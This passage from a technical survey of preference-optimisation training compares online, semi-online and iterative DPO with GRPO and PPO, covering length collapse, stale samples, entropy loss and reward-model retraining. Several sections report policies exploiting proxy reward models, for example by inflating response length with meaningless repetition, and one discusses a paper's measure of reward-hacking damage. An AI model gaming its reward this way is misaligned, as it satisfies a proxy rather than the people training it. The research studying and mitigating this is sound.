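Lanchantin and colleagues tried to use more of the samples, either by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one or by adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither change substantially affected the results. Adding a term that rewards the policy for keeping the winning response's probability high didn't help either, probably because that probability barely fell in these runs, whereas it fell a lot in Tang and colleagues' offline runs.

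### Length collapse and the refreshed reference

When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in the mathematics runs, online DPO was prone to length collapse, in which responses became very short and the validation reward fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the winners tended to be short. The policy apparently learned to shorten its answers at the expense of correctness. When they refreshed the reference, training stayed stable and the responses gradually grew longer.

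This is surprising, because a fixed reference is supposed to restrain the policy. If the reference gets the current weights before every update, it is identical to the policy at that moment, and the implicit reward of every response is zero. Every pair then has the same weight in the DPO gradient, and $\beta$ only scales the step. Two-response RLOO without a KL penalty moves the policy in the same direction when one answer is correct and the other isn't. The GRPO runs had a KL coefficient of only 0.001, so the two methods were making rather similar updates, which may be why they scored alike.

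With a fixed reference, a pair's weight depends on log ratios summed over every token. At $\beta = 0.1$, an average shift of 0.05 nats per token over 1,000 tokens changes the implicit reward by 5, which is enough to move a pair's weight from half its maximum to under 1% or over 99%. A few long responses could then dominate a batch. This may explain the instability, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test it. They found that faster training also made length collapse more likely.

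Refreshing the reference lets the policy drift further, which is less dangerous when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in their chat runs. But some developers refresh it even when they use a learned reward model. In the online DPO of *Humanline* (2025), both the policy and the reference start each round from the latest checkpoint.

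### Sudden breakdowns

Lanchantin and colleagues also report frequent training collapses in which DPO suddenly broke down. A larger epsilon in the Adam optimiser made these less common. Adam divides the running average of the gradient, $m$, by a measure of its recent size, $\sqrt{v}$, so that the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a parameter's gradient is steady at $10^{-6}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam takes 99% of a full-sized step, but with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ it takes only 1%. A small epsilon therefore turns tiny, noisy gradients into large updates. The larger value slows training, which Lanchantin and colleagues say one can offset with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping.

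The mathematics runs used an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, while the chat runs kept $10^{-8}$ and clipped gradients ten times more tightly. In the chat runs, refreshing the generator only every 100 updates was too unstable to use. At 32 prompts per update, that interval covers the 1,000 prompts about three times. The same interval worked well in mathematics, which had far more prompts, a moving reference and a larger epsilon, so the age of the samples may not have been the only cause of the instability in chat.

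### What chat training did to mathematics

In chat, responses grew longer because the proxy gave longer ones higher scores, and this problem gets worse over complete rounds of training. Choosing checkpoints by length-normalised reward reduced the effect on the final model, but training still rewarded longer responses.

Chat training also harmed math ability, which the chat benchmarks barely measure. After online DPO on chat alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The next table gives the results when Lanchantin and colleagues combined chat and math training. GPT-4o judged the chat results.

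| Online DPO on | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Chat | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6 | 57.1 |

(The AlpacaEval figures for the starting model and the chat model are higher here than in the first table, so they are comparable only within this one.)

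Training on chat after mathematics erased the mathematics gains and left the model worse at mathematics than it was at the start. Mixing mathematics and chat prompts in each batch avoided this. Training on mathematics after chat raised the chat scores, perhaps because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions. The high AlpacaEval score of the model that trained on chat last is harder to attribute to its mathematics training, because that run used 100,000 chat prompts and the chat-only run used 1,000.

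Tests with checkable answers are a cheap way to notice such losses, even when the goal is better chat.

### Falling entropy and loss of variety

Entropy, a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its next token, fell sharply in the online and semi-online mathematics runs with both DPO and GRPO, and fell less in chat. Offline DPO showed no fall, but only because Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the generator's responses, and the offline generator never changed. They added an entropy reward at several strengths but found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout training.

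A policy with low entropy tends to give the same few answers, which is a problem for creative writing and for generating training data. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this loss of variety with a simple task. They repeatedly gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same prompt, asking for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. A program gave each response a reward of 1 if the format was valid and 0 otherwise. To measure variety, they divided the number of distinct values for each attribute by the number of valid responses, then averaged the results over the three attributes.

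| Training | Average variety | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online DPO taught the model the format almost perfectly, but the model's responses lost about two thirds of their variety, far more than with offline DPO. The reward didn't require this loss, because all valid responses have the same reward and the optimum of the KL-regularised objective therefore keeps their relative frequencies unchanged.

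The loss comes from how training proceeds. Names that the policy generates frequently also appear frequently among the winners, so the updates raise their scores more than those of rare names. In online training, the next batch then contains even more of the common names. Offline training lacks this feedback because its samples don't change.

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how pairs are chosen. It takes the rarest response among those with rewards near the top as the winner, and the most common response among those with rewards near the bottom as the loser. A response can count as rare because it has a low probability under the policy or because it uses unusual words. In the persona task, all valid responses had the same reward, so DivPO mostly compared rare valid answers with common valid ones, along with some ordinary pairs to teach the format. It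 more than doubled the variety of the starting model's responses.

DivPO also worked with a learned proxy. When the task was to list five words for a story with a given title, offline DivPO produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, while the proxy's quality score fell by 6%. But the same proxy had helped to choose the pairs, so its score is weak evidence that the unusual words were good. Favouring rare, high-scoring responses could also select more of the proxy's mistakes. In the earlier worked example, DivPO would favour response C, which is rare and badly overrated.

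### How PPO, RLOO and online DPO cope with stale samples

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, compared several methods in a set-up that separates proxy from gold reward. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and relabelled the Reddit summarisation pairs with it. They then trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia reward model on these labels and used it, frozen, as the proxy reward to train a policy of the same size.

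In each round, the policy generated enough summaries for $N$ updates before training on any of them. At $N = 1$ every sample was fresh, while at $N = 64$ the last update in each round used samples generated 63 updates earlier. Every run had 256 updates of 512 samples, so at $N = 64$ the policy generated new summaries only four times.

They measured success as the gold win rate against human-written summaries. They measured drift as the starting checkpoint's perplexity on the policy's summaries, which is higher when the checkpoint assigns them lower probability. This only approximates KL divergence, because a policy that keeps repeating a few summaries to which the checkpoint assigns high probability has low perplexity, although its KL could be high.

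For PPO, the gold win rate fell as $N$ increased, with little difference between $N = 1$ and $N = 2$. When Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against drift, however, the runs all followed roughly the same curve. Old samples slowed PPO's progress along the curve but didn't increase the drift at a given win rate. Longer training might therefore have closed some of the gap.

PPO did best with fresh samples, and online DPO handled older ones best. At $N = 4$, online DPO had a higher win rate and lower drift than PPO and RLOO. At $N = 64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

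Noukhovitch and colleagues had already modified RLOO. Its usual update ignores which policy generated the samples, and in a version with that gradient, performance dropped to zero by $N = 16$. They therefore multiplied each response's advantage by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$ and clipped this ratio as in PPO. The modified version was much more robust, but still less robust than online DPO.

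They suspected that online DPO benefited from comparing two responses to the same prompt. To check whether sampling two responses was enough by itself, they also fine-tuned a policy on only the better of the two. This method lost much of its performance as the samples aged. They concluded that the contrast between winner and loser may be what makes DPO robust to older samples.

Noukhovitch and colleagues' result is compatible with Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, even though fine-tuning on winners was the loss that tolerated shuffled data there. Fine-tuning on winners can do little more than imitate the best samples it gets. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data included good responses from late in an online run, whereas Noukhovitch and colleagues' stale samples came only from earlier, weaker policies.

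Clipping may also contribute to the difference between the methods. In the modified RLOO, the clipped ratio covers a whole response, so it reaches the limit quickly. If each of 50 tokens becomes 0.4% more likely, the response becomes 22% more likely, which exceeds a limit of 20% and can remove the response from the update. DPO has no such cut-off. Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

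### Larger policies and larger reward models

Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the online DPO runs with policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the 410-million-parameter proxy. Old samples hurt the larger policies less. The runs with $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended far from the best combination of win rate and drift at 410 million parameters, but even the run with $N = 64$ came close to it at 2.8 billion.

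With the policy kept at 410 million parameters, a larger proxy reward model let it reach the same gold win rate with less drift, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work would suggest. But it didn't make the policy more tolerant of old samples. At $N = 64$, the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate.

### Generating and training at the same time

These results suggested that samples one update old would do almost no harm. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore ran generation and training at the same time on separate processors. While the trainer processes one batch, the generator produces the next with the latest weights it has received, so each batch is one update old when the trainer uses it.

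On summarisation, this asynchronous version of online DPO matched the synchronous version's final win rate and drift at all three model sizes, and it was 25% faster with the largest model. Overlapping generation and training accounts for only part of that speedup, because the synchronous runs generated text with a slow training library while the asynchronous runs used a specialised one.

The chat experiment was fairer because both versions used the fast library. Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written examples, trained a reward model on pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and ran online DPO. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, up from 31.8% before preference training. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons, so these win rates are closer to proxy than to gold reward, but they still show that the overlap did no visible harm.

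The time saved by overlapping generation and training is limited by the slower process. In the chat runs, generation took 21 seconds per update and training took 33, so a synchronous run of 233 updates needed about 209 minutes. Perfect overlap would have cut this to 128 minutes. The asynchronous run took 151 minutes because the two processes slowed each other down and had to exchange weights and text. It therefore saved 28% of the time. The headline figure of 38% comes from another pair of timings for the same experiment.

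This small delay also barely affected PPO, whose win rate was 53.0% with synchronous training and 52.6% with asynchronous training. On GSM8K, where a program checked the answers, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO scored 52.2% synchronously and 52.6% asynchronously. Asynchronous training took 129 minutes instead of 218.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also looked for ways to use idle processors. If generation is the bottleneck, the trainer can make two or three updates on each batch. This raised the win rate per sample for the two smaller models, but they drifted further to reach a given win rate.

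If training is the bottleneck, the generator can produce four responses instead of two, and DPO can train on the best and worst. This roughly doubled the average gap in proxy reward within a pair, and the policy reached the same gold win rate in half as many updates. The run was about 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one, but the policy again drifted more.

### Collapse in asynchronous GRPO

Work from 2026 shows how old samples can cause training collapse in reinforcement learning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, studied methods that correct for old samples by weighting each response by its probability ratio, $w = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio multiplies over tokens, so a response in which each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely has a weight of about 145. A few such responses can dominate an update. The effective sample size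 measures how many responses really count:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 50 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 5. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on samples up to 10 updates old, the effective sample size collapsed first. The KL divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the samples then jumped, and the reward dropped sharply. Capping the weights delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Their method lowers the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce noise. It stayed stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

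The DPO loss has no such weights, so it avoids this failure. Old samples can still cause problems, as Meta's unstable chat runs showed.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that stability depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. With Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, doubling the interval from 8 to 16 updates halved the highest tested learning rate at which training stayed stable. The runs that collapsed did so after a number of updates inversely proportional to the learning rate (32 updates at $10^{-6}$ and 320 at $10^{-7}$). The researchers could time a collapse only to the nearest refresh, so this relationship is probably less exact than it appears.

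A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. With a refresh every 32 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ but was still stable after about 1,400 updates at $8\times10^{-8}$, a difference that a short trial run could easily fail to show.

These limits apply to plain GRPO and don't carry over directly to other methods. Meta's semi-online mathematics runs used a refresh interval of 100 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of the two is about 40 times the largest that Song and colleagues found stable, though the comparison is loose because Meta's larger Adam epsilon made its steps smaller than the learning rate suggests. Reinforcement learning can also work well with old samples if the method suits them. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat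 GRPO on competition mathematics and code while using samples more efficiently.

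## Repeated rounds: response length, starting points and renewed reward models

Many teams that want fresh samples use iterative DPO, which repeats offline DPO in a few large rounds, instead of building an online trainer. In each round, the latest policy generates responses to thousands of prompts, a reward model labels the pairs, and the policy trains on them for an epoch or more. This works with ordinary offline code and leaves time between rounds to inspect the model or collect new human labels. But teams have to decide which policy to start the next round from, which one to use as the reference, and whether to keep the old reward model.

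### How drift accumulates

The usual choice is to make the last policy both the starting point and the reference. As shown earlier for sampled labels, $n$ full rounds against one proxy then have the same endpoint as a single round with $\beta/n$. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a version in which the reward can change between rounds. If round $i$ fits the implicit reward $r_i$, the policy after $n$ rounds is

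$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The rewards from each round add up, including their errors. Suppose each $r_i$ is the gold reward plus an error. With a frozen proxy, the error is the same every round, so four rounds multiply both the gold reward and the error by four. If a team retrains the reward model each round and the new errors are independent of the old ones, four rounds still multiply the gold reward by four but typically only double the total error. Reward models trained on similar data will share some errors, so the benefit is probably smaller in practice.

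A reward model's bias toward long answers is one error that persists from round to round. Suppose the reward model adds 0.001 to a response's score for every token, so that 100 extra tokens raise its chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%. If the original model's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, each round at $\beta = 0.1$ adds $0.001\times100^2/0.1 = 100$ tokens to the mean.

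| Round | Mean length | KL from this round's reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 tokens | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 2 | 500 tokens | 0.5 nats | 2.0 nats |
| 3 | 600 tokens | 0.5 nats | 4.5 nats |

A developer who monitors only the KL divergence from the current reference would see 0.5 nats every round, even as the divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds.

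Moving the reference also speeds up drift under hard labels, even though these labels set no finite endpoint. Pairs like those the policy has already pushed far apart would have almost no gradient under the old reference, but with the new one they start again at half the maximum weight. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises the related concern that if noisy labels have distorted the last policy, using it as the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective.

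### The case for moving the reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also makes a good argument for refreshing the reference in reinforcement learning. It constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. A plain policy gradient nevertheless drives the probability of that response close to zero while the average reward rises, presumably because other fairly good responses gain faster. Training then stalls for an exponentially long time, even with exact gradients. A KL penalty to the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the early drop in that probability.

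Moving the reference allows a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each step small and easy to optimise. If every round reaches its optimum, the average reward after $n$ rounds is within $\beta\log C/n$ of the maximum, where $1/C$ is the starting probability of a best response to a single prompt. For example, if the original model gives a best response once in a thousand samples, $\beta = 1$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then 70 rounds bring the average reward within 0.1 of the maximum. A fixed reference with $\beta = 1/70$ has the same optimum, so the advantage of moving the reference is that this optimum is easier to reach.

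Huang and colleagues treat the training reward as the true goal, so when the proxy reward model is frozen, their guarantee covers only the proxy reward. They analyse simplified versions of PPO and GRPO and some squared-loss methods, but not the logistic DPO loss. For iterative DPO, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each idealised round moves the policy closer to the optimum implied by whatever judge supplies the preferences.

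### Responses that grow longer every round

He and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with a small ranking model called PairRM as the proxy. The average response grew from 1,676 characters to 2,369, then 2,529 and 2,736. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 25.4%, 26.9% and 30.0%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.64 to 7.43. They attribute the growth in length to PairRM, which more often picks longer responses as winners, and to the model then training on its own increasingly long responses.

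Their proposed method extrapolates after each round, pushing the policy further in the direction it has just moved. This raised the final win rate to 31.7% and the response length to 2,950 characters. By their theorem, if the reward is unchanged, three rounds with their setting reweight the original model as much as 3.7 ordinary rounds. A lower $\beta$ or an extra round might therefore have produced some of the gain.

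Responses can grow much longer than this. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, another 7-billion-parameter model, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model called Starling. The first round used existing responses from a public dataset. In the second and third, the latest policy wrote two responses per prompt, and the higher-scoring one was treated as preferred. After the third round, the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4, and the extra text contained meaningless repetition.

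Their remedy adds the difference in length to the DPO loss, an idea that Park and colleagues had proposed for offline training:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the winner's log ratio minus the loser's, as before, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.02. At the start of a round $\rho$ is zero, and ordinary DPO would give every pair a weight of 0.5. With the length term, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser gets a weight of 0.12, and one 100 tokens shorter gets 0.88. The policy therefore learns mainly from pairs in which the shorter response won.

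With sampled labels, this loss has the same optimum as ordinary DPO with the reward $r - \alpha|y|$, so it would exactly cancel a constant bonus per token if $\alpha$ matched the bonus. It is less reliable with hard labels, because the length term then changes only the size of each pair's gradient, not its direction, and training still makes a long winner more likely relative to a short loser. If the proxy almost always prefers the longer response, the penalty slows the growth in length but doesn't reverse it.

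In this experiment, the length penalty was enough to keep responses from growing longer. Liu and colleagues left it out of the first round, and the average length then stayed almost constant at 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
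| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

(The paper's text puts the length-controlled win rate without the penalty at 12%. That is almost certainly a slip for the 12-point difference between the raw and length-controlled figures in its results.)

The penalty improved every score except the raw win rate, which favours long answers. It is less clear whether three rounds were better than one. On Arena Hard, a single round of DPO beat both three-round versions. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 65.8% over the three penalised rounds, although it had risen slightly after the first.

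The large gains on AlpacaEval should also be read with some caution, because GPT-4 ranked the responses in the dataset used to train the Starling reward model, and a version of GPT-4 also judged the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses from the final policy and kept the one Starling scored highest, the length-controlled win rate rose further, to 61.6%. This means the policy had not yet gained all it could from the reward model, at least as measured by this benchmark.

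### A loss that distrusts its labels

A length penalty corrects one known fault. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) address the broader problem that a few misleading labels on rarely compared responses can have too much influence. A poor response may win its only comparison by chance, or a good one may lose. They prove that DPO, IPO and several related methods can fail in both ways, even when the policy stays close to the reference in KL divergence.

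POWER-DL has two parts. The first chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function that still fits the preference data reasonably well. In practice, this gives a DPO-like loss with no reference policy. The loss divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a term that keeps the preferred responses likely, which protects against poor responses that were preferred by chance.

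The second part lets the labels change during training. Take a pair whose recorded label always names response 1 as the winner, and let $d$ be the log of the policy's probability of response 1 over that of response 2. In the simplified version that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, the label $l$ starts at 1, and the two quantities move together:

$$\dot d = a\mu\,\big(l - \sigma(d)\big), \qquad \dot l = -\gamma\,\big(l - \sigma(d)\big)$$

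where $a$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is how often this comparison appears in the data, and $\gamma$ is the speed at which labels adapt. The policy moves towards the label while the label moves towards what the policy already believes, and training on the pair stops when they meet. Dividing one equation by the other shows that $d$ can rise by at most $a\mu/\gamma$. If the policy starts out indifferent, it ends up favouring response 1 with a probability of 51% when $a\mu/\gamma$ is 0.1, 60% when it is 1 and 84% when it is 10. A fixed hard label would take all three to 100%.

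Rare comparisons therefore barely move the policy, while common ones move it a lot. In a real dataset almost every pair of responses appears only once, so whether a comparison counts as common presumably depends on whether similar pairs push the policy in the same direction.

For the three-round test, Rashidinejad and Tian started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts. In each round, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses from the policy. They compared their method with DPO and with SimPO, which also drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The last column comes from their main experiment, which used all the prompts in a single offline round.

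| Method and benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.0% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.0% | 43.2% |
| POWER-DL, AlpacaEval 2 | 41.4% | 43.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| DPO, Arena Hard | 31.6% | 37.8% | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO, Arena Hard | 28.7% | 28.9% | 32.6% | 26.8% |
| POWER-DL, Arena Hard | 34.4% | 39.8% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

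The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled. The starting model scored 33.4% on AlpacaEval and 23.0% on Arena Hard. DPO gained almost nothing after the second round, while POWER-DL kept improving. SimPO's results suggest that dividing by length isn't enough to explain the difference. The changing labels don't fully explain it either, because POWER-DL without them still scored 46.9% on AlpacaEval 2 in the single-round experiment, more than halfway from DPO's score to the full method's.

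But the rounds themselves look less useful in the last column. On AlpacaEval 2, all three methods did better after one offline round on all the prompts than after three rounds that each used a third of them, and on Arena Hard only SimPO gained much from the rounds. The settings may have suited the single round better, so this is weak evidence against fresh samples, which helped a great deal in Meta's experiments. Still, each round also adds new prompts and more training, so we can't credit the new samples for a rising score from one round to the next without further evidence.

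It is also unclear whether DPO levelled off because of overoptimisation, since the table doesn't include the proxy reward. The theory behind POWER-DL concerns labels that are wrong by chance, but a frozen reward model repeats the same kinds of mistake. If those mistakes are common, the changing labels will treat them as well supported.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

New gold labels can correct such mistakes. The D2PO runs collected them during training, but a team that works in rounds can collect labels for a whole batch of the latest policy's responses and train a new reward model before continuing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how best to do this over four rounds.

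The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and models for simulating human feedback. The gold model, which stood in for human judgement, was a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and most of the proxy reward models had only 70 million parameters. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new proxy was trained on the labels, and PPO optimised the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. The experiments varied what each round carried over from earlier ones, and nearly all the results are averages of eight runs.

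| What carries over | Options | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | the latest batch, a fixed-size sample from all batches, or everything | Everything worked best; the sample did slightly better than the latest batch |
| Reward models | the latest, the mean or minimum of all their scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter proxies |
| Starting policy | the original fine-tuned checkpoint, the last policy, or a blend of weights | The original checkpoint was the most reliable |

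In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when drift exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original checkpoint kept a positive gold score at the same drift, regardless of which data the proxy was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round but never closed, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

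Keeping all the data helps partly because the fourth proxy then trains on four times as many comparisons as the first. Combining old and new reward models looked more useful when Wolf and colleagues increased the proxy size to 160 million parameters. Taking the mean or minimum of the scores then worked nearly as well as retraining on all the data, but it requires running every reward model during training.

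### Which starting points recover

The choice of starting policy mattered most when an early round had gone wrong. Runs that continued from the last policy overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Runs with the same data that restarted from the original checkpoint improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. After so much training, they argue, the policy's responses were no longer varied enough for a better reward model to help.

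Blending, which starts each round at a point between the previous round's starting and final weights, worked better than continuing. The average gold score rose steadily, and more so with the larger proxy, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover. Restarting has a drawback too, because every round has to relearn whatever the last policy had got right.

These experiments changed the starting point and the KL reference together, so they can't show which change caused the damage. The KL penalty was also tiny. At a coefficient of 0.0001, a drift of 200 nats subtracts 0.02 from the reward. A policy trained with a stronger penalty, or stopped earlier, might have remained a usable starting point.

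Wolf and colleagues didn't test DPO, and some of their findings probably apply to it better than others. Those about the reward model should transfer best, because keeping all the labels makes a proxy reward model more accurate regardless of which algorithm later optimises against it. A policy that no longer produces varied responses should also be hard to improve with DPO, since a pair of nearly identical responses provides little information.

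Restarting from the original checkpoint affects PPO and DPO differently. PPO samples from the restarted policy, so it trains that policy on its own responses. In iterative DPO, the pairs usually come from the previous round's policy. Restarting DPO with those pairs trains the original checkpoint on responses it would rarely produce, and Tang and colleagues found that offline training on such pairs barely helped. A DPO user who wants to restart should therefore sample new responses from the original checkpoint and label them with the new reward model, or run DPO online within each round.

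*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) provides a little direct evidence on restarts with DPO. Personality traits such as misanthropy didn't grow stronger over repeated cycles of DPO when each cycle started from the initial model. That experiment used the initial model's responses as the rejected ones instead of ranking samples with a reward model, so it is more relevant to whether habits accumulate than to whether the policy exploits a reward model.

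### Does a cautious first round backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a high $\beta$ in the first round makes the policy a worse starting point for online training, even though it should limit overoptimisation in that round. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with offline DPO at $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then trained each checkpoint online against three small reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with $\beta$, from 31 to 43 to 146.

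The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Three numbers fall into rising order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level below 5% can't be right. The online stage used a policy gradient instead of DPO. Its penalty for leaving the starting checkpoint was also proportional to $\beta$, so the runs differed in their online training as well as their starting points.

The damage measure is a bigger problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the GSM8K accuracy by their starting values, subtract the second ratio from the first, and add up the positive differences over the run. For most of training the difference was negative, which means that accuracy had risen more than the proxy reward relative to the start, or fallen less. The paper describes this as the proxy overestimating true performance, but the opposite is true. In the low-$\beta$ run the difference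 reached −3 million, which makes sense only if one of the starting values was almost zero. The measure excludes all the negative values and ranks the runs by the few positive ones.

The proposed mechanism, that a high $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy and leaves it few ways to improve except by exploiting the reward models, is not well supported either. The paper states the entropy claim as a proposition, but its proof concludes that entropy rises with $\beta$. Neither is true in general, because the effect depends on the reference policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, entropy rises from 0.96 nats at $\beta = 1$ to 1.03 at $\beta = 4$, then falls towards the reference policy's 0.94 as $\beta$ becomes very large. The measured entropies of the three Qwen3 checkpoints were almost identical, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-$\beta$ policy gained entropy during online training.

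A fair test would use the same online penalty for every checkpoint, repeat each run with several seeds, and compare gold reward at equal drift from the original model. Until someone runs this test, the paper does not justify choosing a lower $\beta$ for the first round.

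## How to read a comparison with online PPO

The usual evidence that PPO beats DPO comes from three 2024 papers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites one of them for the view that carefully tuned PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. In two of the papers, every DPO run was offline, so PPO differed from DPO in its fresh samples, reward model and loss at once. The third also tested DPO in repeated rounds with newly generated responses.

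### PPO against iterative DPO

The third paper, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), opens with the objection that a policy can minimise the offline DPO loss while favouring a response nobody has labelled. Rafailov and colleagues also raised this objection.

The safety experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and comparisons labeled separately for helpfulness and safety. If both responses were safe, the more helpful one was preferred. Otherwise, the safer one was. The iterative DPO runs used a learned reward model and made the latest policy the next reference. They count as semi-online, with long gaps between refreshes. Two evaluation models not used in training scored the results.

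| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then offline DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| The same, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Extra fine-tuning on safe responses, then offline DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Extra fine-tuning, then four rounds of iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Extra fine-tuning, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

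Iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety but not on helpfulness, where its results barely changed over the four rounds. This is the paper's best evidence for PPO, because both methods got their training signal from a learned reward model.

The gap was smaller on Anthropic's dialogue data. An outside reward model scored offline DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO in 28%, with the rest tied.

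PPO owed part of its success to three settings:

- Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards no longer sets the size of the update.
- Large batches make each update less noisy. The basic version used 64 responses.
- A moving-average reference follows the policy slowly, with $\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$ after each update. At $\alpha = 0.99$ it trails by roughly 100 updates.

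Xu and colleagues added these one at a time. The last two columns below show the share of problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
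| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |
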